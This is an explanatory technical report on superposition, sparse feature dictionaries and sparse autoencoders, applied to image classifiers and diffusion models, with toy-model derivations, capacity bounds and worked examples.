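# Superposition and Sparse Feature Dictionaries in Vision and Diffusion Models

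## Features, neurons and how an image generator works

Superposition is the hypothesis that one layer of a neural network can represent more properties of its input than the layer has dimensions, because the properties lie along overlapping directions and only a few are present at a time. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, use this idea to explain why single units are often hard to interpret. It also gave them a reason to build sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that break a layer's activity into a few items from a large learned dictionary. Most of this work has been on language models, but researchers have since applied the same tools to image generators. There, a dictionary that fits the activity well does not by itself show that superposition is present.

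### Activation vectors, neurons and directions

A network processes its input in pieces called tokens. In a language model, tokens are words and fragments of words, and in many image models they are small patches of the picture. For each token, a layer produces a list of numbers called the activation vector, whose length is the layer's width. A neuron is a single position in this list. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as fur or a curved edge, whether or not any method has found it.

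Definitions of a feature vary. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and did not insist on any of them. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require that a feature's activation both predict a concept and causally influence it.

Under the linear representation hypothesis, each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activation vectors. The length of an activation vector along that direction gives the feature's strength. When several features are present, their contributions add.

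In a layer of width 2, fur might have the direction (0.8, 0.6) and wheels the direction (0.6, −0.8). A patch with fur at strength 5 then gives the vector 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4, 3). A wheel at strength 10 adds 10 × (0.6, −0.8) = (6, −8), so a patch with both gives (10, −5). Multiplying this vector by the fur direction, entry by entry, and summing the results recovers the strength of fur, 10 × 0.8 + (−5) × 0.6 = 5. The same operation with the wheel direction gives 10. Both results are exact because the two directions are at right angles.

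The first neuron alone is much less informative. It rises for both fur and wheels, so you cannot tell from its value of 10 how much of each is there. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. The layer has two dimensions for its two features, so they are not crowded. The neuron is confusing only because the features do not line up with it.

A third feature in a two-neuron layer can't be perpendicular to both of the others. If sky has the direction (1, 0), a patch of plain sky at strength 5 produces the activation (5, 0). The fur reading is then 4 and the wheel reading 3, though the patch contains neither. These errors are called interference. Features are in superposition when a layer represents more of them than it has neurons, which causes some interference.

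Whether a neuron is worth studying on its own depends on the architecture. Many layers apply a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to each position of the vector separately. This distinguishes the positions from all other directions and makes features somewhat more likely to line up with them. Elhage and colleagues mostly use "neuron" only for such positions. A transformer's residual stream, the running total to which each block adds its output, has no comparable operation. Rotating every vector there and undoing the rotation in the weights that read it would leave the network's output unchanged.

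The strong version of the linear hypothesis holds that every concept has a direction, while the weak version holds that only some do. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version, since simple linear readouts work for many concepts and adding a single direction can change what a model does. They cite a growing list of nonlinear representations as evidence against the strong version, and they treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation for some settings.

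### Cars among the dog neurons

The word "superposition" entered this literature through *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which examined, one by one, the neurons of InceptionV1, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into categories. Many of the neurons were interpretable. In one early-layer family, each neuron responded to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels at a particular orientation. The team supported this interpretation with seven kinds of evidence, including responses to synthetic test images and the weights that feed the neurons.

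Other neurons were harder to interpret. Neuron 4e:55 responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When the team generated images to excite it as strongly as possible, they got whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no common quality that would explain all three responses.

The connections between layers suggested a cause. In mixed4c, a middle-to-late layer, one neuron detected cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer had no pure car neuron. Instead, the network spread the car signal over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues named this superposition and interpreted it as a way to save neurons, since a later layer can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two don't appear together. They also noted that an n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular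 ones.

The network had already separated cars from everything else before it mixed them with dogs, so the car neuron is good evidence that the mixing was not a failure to tell the two apart. It is weaker evidence for superposition, as the term is now used, because nobody had counted the features in either layer.

Polysemantic neurons can also have causes other than superposition. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes two. Features may be at right angles to one another but not aligned with individual neurons, as with fur and wheels above. Noise during training, such as randomly switching off neurons, may also lead a network to store one feature redundantly across several neurons. Barez and colleagues likewise cite work by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the features did not outnumber the neurons.

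### How a diffusion model makes a picture

InceptionV1 takes a picture and returns a label, while a text-to-image generator takes a sentence and returns a picture. These generators are usually diffusion models, which *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) calls the dominant approach to image generation.

Training starts from a finished image. A computer mixes it with random noise according to the formula

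x = √a · (image) + √(1 − a) · (noise),

where a lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the noise level rises. At a = 0.64, for instance, the mixture is 0.8 times the image plus 0.6 times the noise. The network receives the mixture and the noise level and has to predict the noise; training reduces the squared difference between its prediction and the noise that went in. Many newer models use a variant called flow matching, in which the mixture moves along a straight line from noise to image and the network predicts the difference between the two ends.

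Generation reverses this process. It starts with pure noise. The network predicts the noise to remove, the sampler removes part of it, and the result goes back into the same network. Each pass is called a denoising step. The number of steps varies widely between systems. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) used 250 to evaluate its models, while *Lens* (Microsoft's Lens team, 2026) used 20 for a current model and 4 for a version trained to use fewer steps.

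Most of these systems denoise a compressed version of the image instead of its pixels. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first trained a separate autoencoder, whose encoder compresses an image into a smaller grid and whose decoder turns the grid back into an image. All the noising and denoising takes place on the grid, and the decoder runs once at the end. The encoder that Peebles and Xie took from Stable Diffusion, the best-known model of this type, turns an image of 256 × 256 pixels in three colours into a grid of 32 × 32 positions with four numbers each, which is 48 times fewer numbers. The compression permanently discards some fine texture and small lettering, and Yan and colleagues trace a recent revival of pixel-space models to that loss.

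Two designs of denoising network matter in this report. The older is the U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the grid in stages, processes it at its smallest, and enlarges it again. Shortcuts carry detail from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. Because the grid is smallest in the middle, an activation vector there covers a much larger part of the picture than one near either end.

The prompt enters the U-Net through cross-attention. A text encoder turns the prompt into one vector per token. Each position in the image produces a query vector, and each prompt token produces a key and a value. The layer scores every key against the query by a dot product, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of the values. The full formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where d is the length of the key vectors. This lets a position where a dog is taking shape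 draw mostly on the word "dog".

The other design is the diffusion transformer. Peebles and Xie cut the compressed grid into small squares and treated each as a token, much as a language model treats a word. With squares of 2 × 2 positions, the 32 × 32 grid gives 256 tokens. The first layer maps the 16 numbers in each square to a vector, whose width stays the same through all the blocks. The width is 384 in their smallest model and 1,152 in the largest. Their models took a category label instead of a text prompt. The label and the noise level together rescaled and shifted the vectors of all tokens in the same way.

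Later text-to-image transformers replaced cross-attention with joint attention, in which image and text tokens all attend to one another. Stable Diffusion switched from a U-Net to a transformer in its third version, a change that *Redirecting the Flow* (2026) attributes mainly to how transformers scale. Lens has 48 joint-attention blocks, takes its text vectors from a language model with 20 billion parameters, and represents a 512 × 512 pixel image as 1,024 tokens.

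Classifier-free guidance also affects nearly every study of these models. At each denoising step, the network runs once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt. The sampler then takes the empty-prompt prediction and adds s times the difference between the two predictions. At s = 1, the result is the prediction with the prompt; larger values push the image harder towards what the prompt describes.

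### Where activations can be read out

A diffusion model therefore has many more places to record activations than a classifier does. Researchers can record the output of any block, at any image position and denoising step, and on either of the two runs used for guidance. The largest model of Peebles and Xie, with 256 tokens and 250 steps, produces 64,000 activation vectors per image at the output of a single block, and guidance doubles that number.

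Where activations are recorded determines which part of the network's computation a finding describes. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval et al., 2026) studies the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.5. It records the output minus the input of the cross-attention layer in the middle block, on the run that includes the prompt, giving one vector per image position per recorded step. Each vector holds what that layer adds under the influence of the prompt. It leaves out whatever else the network carries past the layer at that step, so a dictionary trained on these vectors could miss that information entirely. In a transformer with joint attention, researchers must also choose whether to record image tokens, text tokens or both, since text tokens have their own activation vectors in every block.

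### Five separate claims

To say that an image generator holds its features in superposition, and that a dictionary has found them, is to make five claims at once:

- Features are linear: each corresponds to a direction in activation space.
- Features outnumber the dimensions of the layer.
- Features are sparse: only a few are active on any one activation vector.
- A dictionary recovers them, so that its learned directions match the network's own features.
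- The network uses them: what it computes later, and the picture it produces, depend on them.

Evidence for one of these is often mistaken for evidence of another. Linearity is the easiest to show, but it doesn't establish how many features a layer has, as the layer with fur and wheels shows. Sparsity doesn't establish the number either. A layer of width 1,000 can have sparse features even if there are only a hundred of them, all at right angles to each other. Sparsity matters because rare features can overlap with little interference. The small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained represented more features as the features became rarer.

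Interpretable directions can also appear when a layer has no more features than neurons. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) examined an early layer of 256 neurons in ResNet-50, another image classifier. They grouped the layer's activation vectors into clusters and scored each cluster's direction by how similar the images that most excited it were. The cluster directions scored better than the neurons, which is consistent with superposition, as Klindt and colleagues say. But the scores were about the same with 128, 256 or 512 directions. Because the advantage appears even with half as many directions as neurons, it is equally consistent with a layer that has no more features than neurons but whose features don't align with individual neurons.

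A sparse autoencoder makes it harder to tell how many features a layer holds, because the experimenter sets both the size of the dictionary and the number of elements that may be active. Yeung and colleagues gave theirs 3,840 elements, with an average of 50 active at a time. Because they chose these figures, the number of features in the layer has to come from other evidence. Barez and colleagues point out that dictionary methods can recover interpretable features even where there is no superposition, and they still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

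Showing that a network uses a direction requires an intervention. The common test is steering, which adds the direction to a layer's activations or subtracts it, then checks whether the output changes as expected. A positive result shows that the later layers respond to that direction, but not that the direction is the whole feature. Barez and colleagues give the example of a direction that pushes a language model towards or away from refusing requests, while other structures that also govern refusal may remain unfound. Steering also doesn't show how many other features share the layer.

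## How a layer can hold more features than it has dimensions

We don't have a list of the features in a trained network, so we can't directly check whether they outnumber the dimensions. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing the features themselves. Their toy model takes a list of n numbers, each the strength of one invented feature, passes it through a layer with fewer than n dimensions, and is trained to reconstruct the list.

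### The toy model

The whole network is two lines:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a grid of weights with one column per feature. Column Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, so h is the sum of the directions of the active features, each scaled by its strength. To rebuild the list, the network takes the dot product of h with each direction, adds a bias bᵢ, and replaces negative results with zero. For a single feature this comes to

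x′ᵢ = ReLU(|Wᵢ|² xᵢ + Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the other features. The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference.

Each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others, and an active feature takes a random strength between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where the importance Iᵢ weights the error on feature i.

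Elhage and colleagues first removed the ReLU. With 20 features and 5 dimensions, this linear version stored the five most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the other fifteen, however rarely the features were active. The ReLU version did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became rarer, it began to store extra ones, starting with the less important. These first appeared in antipodal pairs, in which two features point in exactly opposite directions. When the features were very rare, all of them shared dimensions.

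Two features can share one dimension with little error if each is rarely present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, works through an example in which each feature is independently present at strength 1 with probability p and otherwise absent. Feature 1 has direction +1 and feature 2 has direction −1, so h = x₁ − x₂. The readout estimates feature 1 as ReLU(h) and feature 2 as ReLU(−h), which is exact unless both are present. In that case they cancel, h is 0, and the readout misses both, giving a squared error of 2. This happens with probability p², so the average squared error is 2p². Storing only feature 1 and always reading feature 2 as absent gives an average squared error of p. At p = 0.05, the error is 0.005 if the features share the dimension and 0.05 if feature 2 is dropped.

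Sharing the dimension gives lower error than dropping one feature whenever p is below one half. If the dropped feature is instead replaced by its average value, the threshold falls to one third. The ReLU is essential in both cases, because the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance no matter how rare the features are.

### Five features in two dimensions

Training a two-dimensional layer to represent five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, arranges the feature directions as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart (cosine 0.309), and non-neighbouring directions are 144 degrees apart (cosine −0.809).

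If all five directions had length 1 and there were no bias, one feature active at strength 1 would give each of its neighbours an output of 0.309. A negative bias removes this false output, and longer directions bring the active feature's output back up to 1. Let L be the squared length and b the bias. The active feature's output should be 1, so L + b = 1. Its neighbours' outputs should be 0, so 0.309L + b = 0. The solution is L = 1.447 and b = −0.447. The other two features get −1.171 − 0.447 = −1.618, which the ReLU sets to zero.

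The table gives the five outputs for three inputs, numbering the features in order around the pentagon.

| Active at strength 1 | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.447 | 1.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (non-neighbours) | 0 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two neighbouring features are present together, each reads too high. The errors are worse with two non-neighbours, because both read zero and feature 2, which lies between them and is absent, reads 0.447. Weak features also read too low, even when present alone. One at strength 0.5 reads 0.28, and anything below 0.31 reads zero.

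How often this matters depends on p, the probability that a feature is active. If each of the five features is active 5% of the time, two or more are active together in about 2% of inputs. If each is active 50% of the time, that happens in about 81% of inputs, and the pentagon would give wrong readings most of the time.

How much room a feature gets also depends on how often it occurs. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features in the pentagon more frequent, the other four moved away from it, and when they made it rarer, the others moved closer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the pentagon collapsed into two pairs of opposite directions, and the rare feature was no longer represented.

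### How rare is rare enough?

Features can share dimensions even when each is active much more than 5% of the time. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reran the toy model with twice as many features as dimensions, and 74% of the features shared dimensions when each was active 70% of the time. The paper found no sharing at any of seven sparsity levels when the layer had as many dimensions as features.

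Overlap at such high frequencies may not be very useful, though. In a comment published with the original paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case of two features in one dimension and found that when both are common and important, their directions can be nearly the same. The layer then holds roughly their sum, and no readout can determine which one is present. For this reason, *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition as requiring both that the directions overlap and that some decoder can still recover each feature to a stated accuracy. Shi and colleagues use the same definition.

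Measuring overlap alone can also make it look as if a layer has dropped features that it still represents. Elhage and colleagues compute the fraction of a dimension that each feature occupies, which is 1/2 in an antipodal pair and 2/5 in a pentagon. In the rerun's most extreme setting, with 160 features in 20 dimensions and each active 1% of the time, every feature had a fraction of about 0.08. The rerun's own rule would have classed all 160 as dropped, but their directions had a mean squared length of 1.40 and the network rebuilt its inputs well.

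### Room in high dimensions

Layers of real networks have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which leaves more room than two. Two random directions in m dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√m. The largest diffusion transformer built by Peebles and Xie has a width of 1,152, which gives a cosine of about 0.03, within two degrees of perpendicular. One active feature at full strength then changes the reading of any other by about 3%. Arranging the directions carefully improves little on choosing them at random. By a classical bound that Shi and colleagues restate, a layer of this width with ten times as many features as dimensions must contain some pair with an overlap of at least 0.028.

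Disturbances add up when many features are active. If k of them are active at equal strength, the typical error in reading one feature is √(k/m), a rule that *The Ball and the Box* (2026) takes as its starting point. Typical errors are only half the problem, because a layer with thousands of features has thousands of chances for an unusually large one. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, gives a width that is enough to keep all of them in check:

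m ≥ (2k/ε²) · ln(2n/δ).

Here n is the number of features, ε is the largest error allowed, and δ is the chance that at least one reading has a larger error. The formula assumes random directions and no noise besides interference. A simple threshold can tell a feature at strength 1 from an absent one if ε is at most 0.5. With ε = 0.5, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 116 dimensions per active feature.

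| Active features (k) | Typical error at width 1,152 | Width that suffices for 10,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | about 1,200 |
| 50 | 0.21 | about 5,800 |
| 500 | 0.66 | about 58,000 |

The bound is conservative, and a network can tolerate more than one bad input in a hundred, but the table's main pattern still holds. The required width grows only logarithmically with the total number of features, so going from 10,000 features to a million raises it by less than a third. It grows in direct proportion to the number of features active at once.

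A layer needs more dimensions to guarantee an accurate readout on every input than on a typical one. Vompa's formula describes a typical input, on which some interference is positive, some is negative, and much of it cancels. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, require one fixed linear readout to work on every combination of k features, including those in which all the errors have the same sign. The necessary width then grows almost as k². They prove this even when the direction used to read a feature differs from the direction used to write it, and show that adding a bias and an activation function to the readout barely helps. The ReLU helped in the two-feature case because collisions there were rare, but a guarantee for every input must cover even rare collisions.

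Compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics concerned with recovering sparse lists from a few measurements, shows that a smaller width, of order k·ln(n/k), is enough if the decoder can search for the sparsest list that could have produced h. That search takes more computation than a single layer performs.

All these results allow exponentially many features as long as k, the number of active features, stays fixed. But if each feature is active with a fixed frequency p, then k grows with the number of features n and is about pn. Elhage and colleagues put this into the compressed-sensing bound and found that the required width is proportional to n·p·ln(1/p). The limit on features per dimension therefore depends only on p. Lowering p from 10% to 0.1% raises that limit about 33-fold.

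Training seems to follow this curve. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the toy model with n = 10,000 features, about k = 50 of them active per input. In narrow layers, training split the features into one group whose directions had normal length and another whose directions had almost zero length, although all the features were equally frequent and equally important. The first group always had more features than the layer had dimensions, so a layer can be in superposition and still lack many features of its input. Above a critical width, every feature had a direction. That width grew as k·ln(n/k), so here it is about 265 times a constant of order one. When frequencies were uneven, the critical width rose and narrower layers left out the rare features.

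### Storing features and computing with them

A stored feature is useful only if later layers can compute with it, and computing with features takes more dimensions than storing them. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute values of 100 inputs using 40 hidden neurons. Each absolute value takes two ReLU neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative, so the layer could handle only 20 inputs without sharing neurons. Each neuron served a single input when the inputs were often nonzero, but several when they were very rarely nonzero.

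In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), Adler and Shavit derive a limit on how many new features a layer can compute. They consider networks that must be able to compute any chosen list of n′ outputs, each of which reports whether a particular pair of features is present. As Shi and colleagues summarise the result, storing the outputs takes a width of order ln n′, whereas computing them takes at least about √(n′ ln n′). A layer of width m can therefore store exponentially many features but compute at most about m²/ln m new ones. At width 1,152, that limit is about 190,000, ignoring constant factors, which is still far more than the width. The limit assumes a fixed number of layers and a fixed precision for each weight. It applies to networks that must handle any list, so a network for a single specialised function may need less width.

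It is less clear whether training finds such shared computations. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute over a network with 50 neurons that had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs. Braun and others reported in 2025 that it did better than a network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest. Bhagat and others then showed that the training target contained an accidental mixture of the inputs, and that the advantage disappeared without it. On the corrected task, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that training with squared error produced a network that handled half of the inputs and ignored the others. Training with the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, produced a network that spread each input over five to seven neurons, with each neuron handling ten to twelve inputs. Squared error was enough to produce shared storage in the toy model, so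 a layer that stores features in superposition may not compute with them that way.

### Features that occur together

The toy model treats features as independent, but features of real data rarely are. Elhage and colleagues tested sets of features that always appear together. Training made their directions perpendicular where possible and placed them side by side otherwise. When there was even less room, it merged each pair into one direction representing their sum. Features that never appear together ended up in opposite directions, where their overlap does no harm.

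Prieto and colleagues trained the toy model on real word co-occurrences. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a Wikipedia corpus, excluding stop-words, and recorded which of them occurred in each block of 20 lines. Each word was a feature with a known frequency. Some of the interference, which earlier work treated as noise, was useful. The direction for "December" overlaps with the one for "Christmas", so an active "December" raises the reading for "Christmas". This often helps, because the two words tend to occur together. The directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order.

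The network could barely recover the word "Beatles" when it was presented alone, but recovered it fairly well alongside the words it usually appears with. Context improved recovery in 81% of the passages that contained the word. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias suppressed the false positive. The direction for such a word therefore measures partly the word and partly the kind of text in which it occurs.

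This arrangement appeared mainly in narrow layers and in networks trained with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, because it needs less total weight. Separating n features by angle and filtering out the remaining interference with a ReLU takes a direction of about unit length for each feature, so the total squared length is about n. If the data vary mostly along m combined directions, storing just those takes a total of only m. In a layer of width 800, a linear decoder could read the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear decoder.

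Prieto and colleagues also warn that activations can form a tidy pattern without any superposition. They trained a network to predict the direction from one American city to another. Its activations formed a map because it stored the cities' coordinates, which are two continuous quantities. Keeping only the activation directions that carried the coordinates gave 93% accuracy, compared with 98% for the full network. They call such quantities value-coding, as opposed to features that are simply present or absent.

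### What this predicts for images

The toy model isn't specific to language, and Elhage and colleagues draw many of their examples from vision. They see no reason why generative models should lack superposition. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the conditions for superposition as a chain of inequalities, in which active features are far fewer than neurons, neurons are far fewer than features, and features are far fewer than the possible patterns of active features. Whether image features meet these conditions depends on the images, and there are good arguments both ways.

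Every image patch has some colour, brightness, position in the frame, texture and degree of blur, whereas a sentence about tax law need not involve dogs or music. Many of these properties of a patch also vary continuously, rather than being present or absent. If a layer represents hundreds of them at every position, the argument for superposition fails at its first step, which assumes that only a few features are active at once.

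There is some evidence that vision models have more features active at once than language models do. *Prisma* (2025), a software toolkit for interpreting vision models, reports that sparse autoencoders trained on CLIP, a network that matches pictures to captions, needed more than 500 active elements per patch to reach an explained variance comparable with that of language dictionaries. Those for the small language model GPT-2 use between 12 and 74 per token. *Prisma* suggests that images are denser in information and lack the steep frequency curve of words, but also that a patch may cover more content than a word. The number of active elements may also overstate the number of features, because one property could take up several elements. Vompa adds that the strengths of active elements fall off steeply in language models and more slowly in vision encoders. A long tail of active features causes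 much more interference when the features are equally strong than when those in the tail are weak.

Diffusion models have a further source of density because they have to predict the noise in their input. Elhage and colleagues note that white noise contains every spatial frequency at once, so a system that has to represent it can't rely on sparsity. In the transformer of Peebles and Xie, each token stands for 16 numbers, and the noise in those numbers is independent and always present. The layers have to carry this noise in some form from input to output, and no dictionary can describe it sparsely.

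The argument that features are rare relies on what images contain. *LVIS* (2019), a dataset with more than 1,000 object categories labelled in 164,000 images, found that a few categories are very common, many are rare, and labelling more images keeps revealing new rare ones. In *Visual Genome* (2016), a dataset of densely described photographs, an image contains about 21 objects on average, and each described region contains between zero and two. If a layer represented 1,000 categories and two were present at each position, each category would be active 0.2% of the time on average. That is rare enough for the n·p·ln(1/p) rule to allow dozens of features per dimension, if its constant is near one.

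An activation vector can carry information from outside its own patch, however. Attention moves information between positions, and each position in the middle of a U-Net covers much of the picture, so a vector there could carry all 21 objects as well as the style and the setting. That is still sparse, because there are thousands of possible objects.

The same reasoning predicts differences between layers. Elhage and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons become more common with depth in InceptionV1, and suggest this is because later layers detect rarer things, such as dog ears rather than edges.

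The two arguments are compatible because, in the toy model, frequent and important features get their own dimensions and rare ones share the rest. If lighting, position, noise and the like fill 200 of 1,152 dimensions, perpendicular to everything else, the remaining 952 can still hold many rare objects in superposition. Having 500 features active would then cause little interference. If the same 500 are scattered over directions that overlap with the objects, the typical error is about 0.66, and the objects are hard to read. Counting a dictionary's active elements doesn't distinguish these cases.

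Image features are also often correlated. Sky, for example, tends to be blue, smooth and near the top of the frame. The results on correlated features suggest that a narrow layer may store that combination along a single direction, which saves room but loses detail. Alternatively, the layer may let blueness and smoothness contribute to the reading of sky, in which case a "sky" direction would also respond to blue walls. Some image properties may also blend in proportions instead of adding up as separate features, which the toy model doesn't cover.

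Within an image generator, these arguments suggest more superposition in activations that carry the content of the prompt than in those that carry the noisy image, because a prompt names only a few of many possible things. The cross-attention output that Yeung and colleagues recorded is therefore one of the likelier places for superposition.

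## How a sparse autoencoder searches for the hidden directions

Elhage and colleagues invented the features of their toy model, but a researcher studying a trained image generator has only a large collection of activation vectors. From these, the researcher must work out a set of directions and how strongly each one contributes to each vector. Mathematicians call this problem dictionary learning, and one of its best-known early solutions came from the study of photographs.

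### Sparse codes for photographs

Simple cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals respond to edges at a particular place, angle and scale. To explain why, Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, described each small patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of basis functions, which are themselves small images. They searched for the functions that minimise

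(squared error of the rebuilt patch) + λ · (cost of spreading activity over many weights).

Olshausen and Field trained 192 functions on patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten photographs of the American northwest. The great majority became localised, oriented stripes much like the receptive fields of simple cells, although the formula has no term for edges. They also ran the algorithm on artificial images they had built from known components, and it recovered those components, including ones that overlapped.

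A patch has 256 pixels, more than the 192 functions in the set, but the algorithm also works with more functions than input dimensions. Olshausen and Field (1997) examined that case in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, and a later lecture by Olshausen, *Things we think we know, and things we should know*, shows 200 functions learned for 144-pixel patches. The sparsity penalty makes overlapping functions compete, so only those that best describe the patch stay active.

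Olshausen and Field used an iterative procedure to compute the weights for each patch. A sparse autoencoder computes these weights in a single pass through a small network, which makes it practical to train on hundreds of millions of vectors.

### From activation vector to reconstruction

Researchers first run the network on many inputs and store the activations from one place in it. For *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) generated images from 1.5 million prompts with SDXL Turbo, a diffusion model that needs only one to four denoising steps. They recorded what each of four transformer blocks added at each of 16 × 16 image positions, which gave 384 million vectors per block.

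The autoencoder then trains on these vectors while the image generator's own weights stay fixed. For an activation vector h, it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc (h − b_pre) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_pre.

The first line is the encoder. It takes the dot product of h with one reading direction per dictionary element, adds a bias, and applies the ReLU to get z, a list with one number per element. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each element's direction, a column of W_dec, by its number in z and adds up the results. The encoder subtracts the offset vector b_pre, and the decoder adds it back. W_dec is an estimate of W in the toy model's equation h = Wx, and z is an estimate of x.

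Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

|h − ĥ|² + λ · Σ zᵢ.

The first term measures how badly the decoder rebuilt the vector. The second term penalises activity, and λ sets how heavily sparsity is weighted relative to accuracy.

For example, suppose the layer of width 2 has the directions (0.8, 0.6) for fur, (0.6, −0.8) for wheels and (1, 0) for sky. The dictionary contains exactly these three directions, the encoder uses the same ones, and b_pre is zero. The input is (5, 1), which is sky at strength 5 plus a small remainder (0, 1) that has no dictionary element of its own. The dot products are 4.6 for fur, 2.2 for wheels and 5 for sky. With a bias of −3 on every element, z becomes (1.6, 0, 2). The decoder returns 1.6 × (0.8, 0.6) + 2 × (1, 0) = (3.28, 0.96), with a squared error of 2.96. At λ = 0.1, the penalty adds 0.36. The code also has a nonzero value for fur, which the patch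 doesn't contain.

### Four ways to keep the code sparse

The penalty in this loss is the L1 norm, the sum of the activations. It distorts the activations because it depends on how strong they are as well as how many there are. If a single direction of length 1 describes a vector at strength s, the loss (s − z)² + λz is lowest when the activation z is s − λ/2, which is too low by λ/2. The autoencoder can also halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction. Early versions prevented this by fixing the directions at length 1. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) instead multiplies each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction.

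TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adopted it for language models because it lets the experimenter set the number of active elements directly and avoids the shrinkage. But it keeps the same number of elements for every input, whether it shows an empty stretch of wall or a crowded street.

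*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which relaxes this limit. It pools the activations of n vectors and keeps the n × k largest, so complicated vectors can use more elements than simple ones. On the language model GPT-2, some tokens used a single element and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison within the batch, because otherwise the code for one image would depend on which other images were processed with it.

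JumpReLU gives each element its own learned threshold θ. Activations above θ pass through unchanged, and those below it become zero. The penalty is λ times the number of active elements, regardless of their strength. The thresholds are hard to train because a tiny change in θ usually changes no activation, so the ordinary gradient is zero. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) instead estimate the effect on the average loss from activations in a narrow window around θ. Raising θ switches those activations off, which lowers the penalty by λ for each one but makes the reconstruction somewhat less accurate. Training adjusts θ until the two effects balance. The number of active elements can't be set in advance, so experimenters usually have to try several values of λ.

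The table gives the result of each rule for the vector (5, 1). BatchTopK is missing because its result depends on the other vectors in the batch.

| Rule | Fur | Wheels | Sky | Rebuilt vector | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no bias | 4.6 | 2.2 | 5 | (10, 1) | 25 |
| ReLU, bias −3 | 1.6 | 0 | 2 | (3.28, 0.96) | 2.96 |
| ReLU, bias −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | (0.4, 0) | 22.16 |
| TopK, k = 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | (5, 0) | 1 |
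| JumpReLU, θ = 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 5 | (5, 0) | 1 |

With a plain ReLU, the bias that removes the false fur reading also removes most of the sky reading. Larger encoder weights could correct this exactly at only one strength of sky. TopK and JumpReLU avoid this by deciding whether an element is active separately from how active it is.

### What the usual measurements mean

The figures papers use to describe a dictionary include its expansion factor and L0. The expansion factor is the number of elements divided by the layer's width. Surkov and colleagues used 5,120 elements for vectors of width 1,280, an expansion factor of 4. L0 is the number of active elements per vector, usually given as an average.

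Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation vector. If the average squared error is 20 for that guess and 1 for the dictionary, the explained variance is 1 − 1/20, or 95%. It is only meaningful alongside the number of active elements and the size of the dictionary. In SDXL Turbo, it rose whenever Surkov and colleagues allowed more active elements, and it tended to rise with a larger dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active elements approaches the width of the layer, and that an unlimited dictionary can reconstruct perfectly with one active element per vector, simply by having an element for every possible vector.

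The fourth figure is the share of dead elements, which Templeton and colleagues define as those that stay inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of elements were dead without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million elements by starting the encoder as a copy of the decoder and adding a second loss that trains the dead elements to predict the remaining error.

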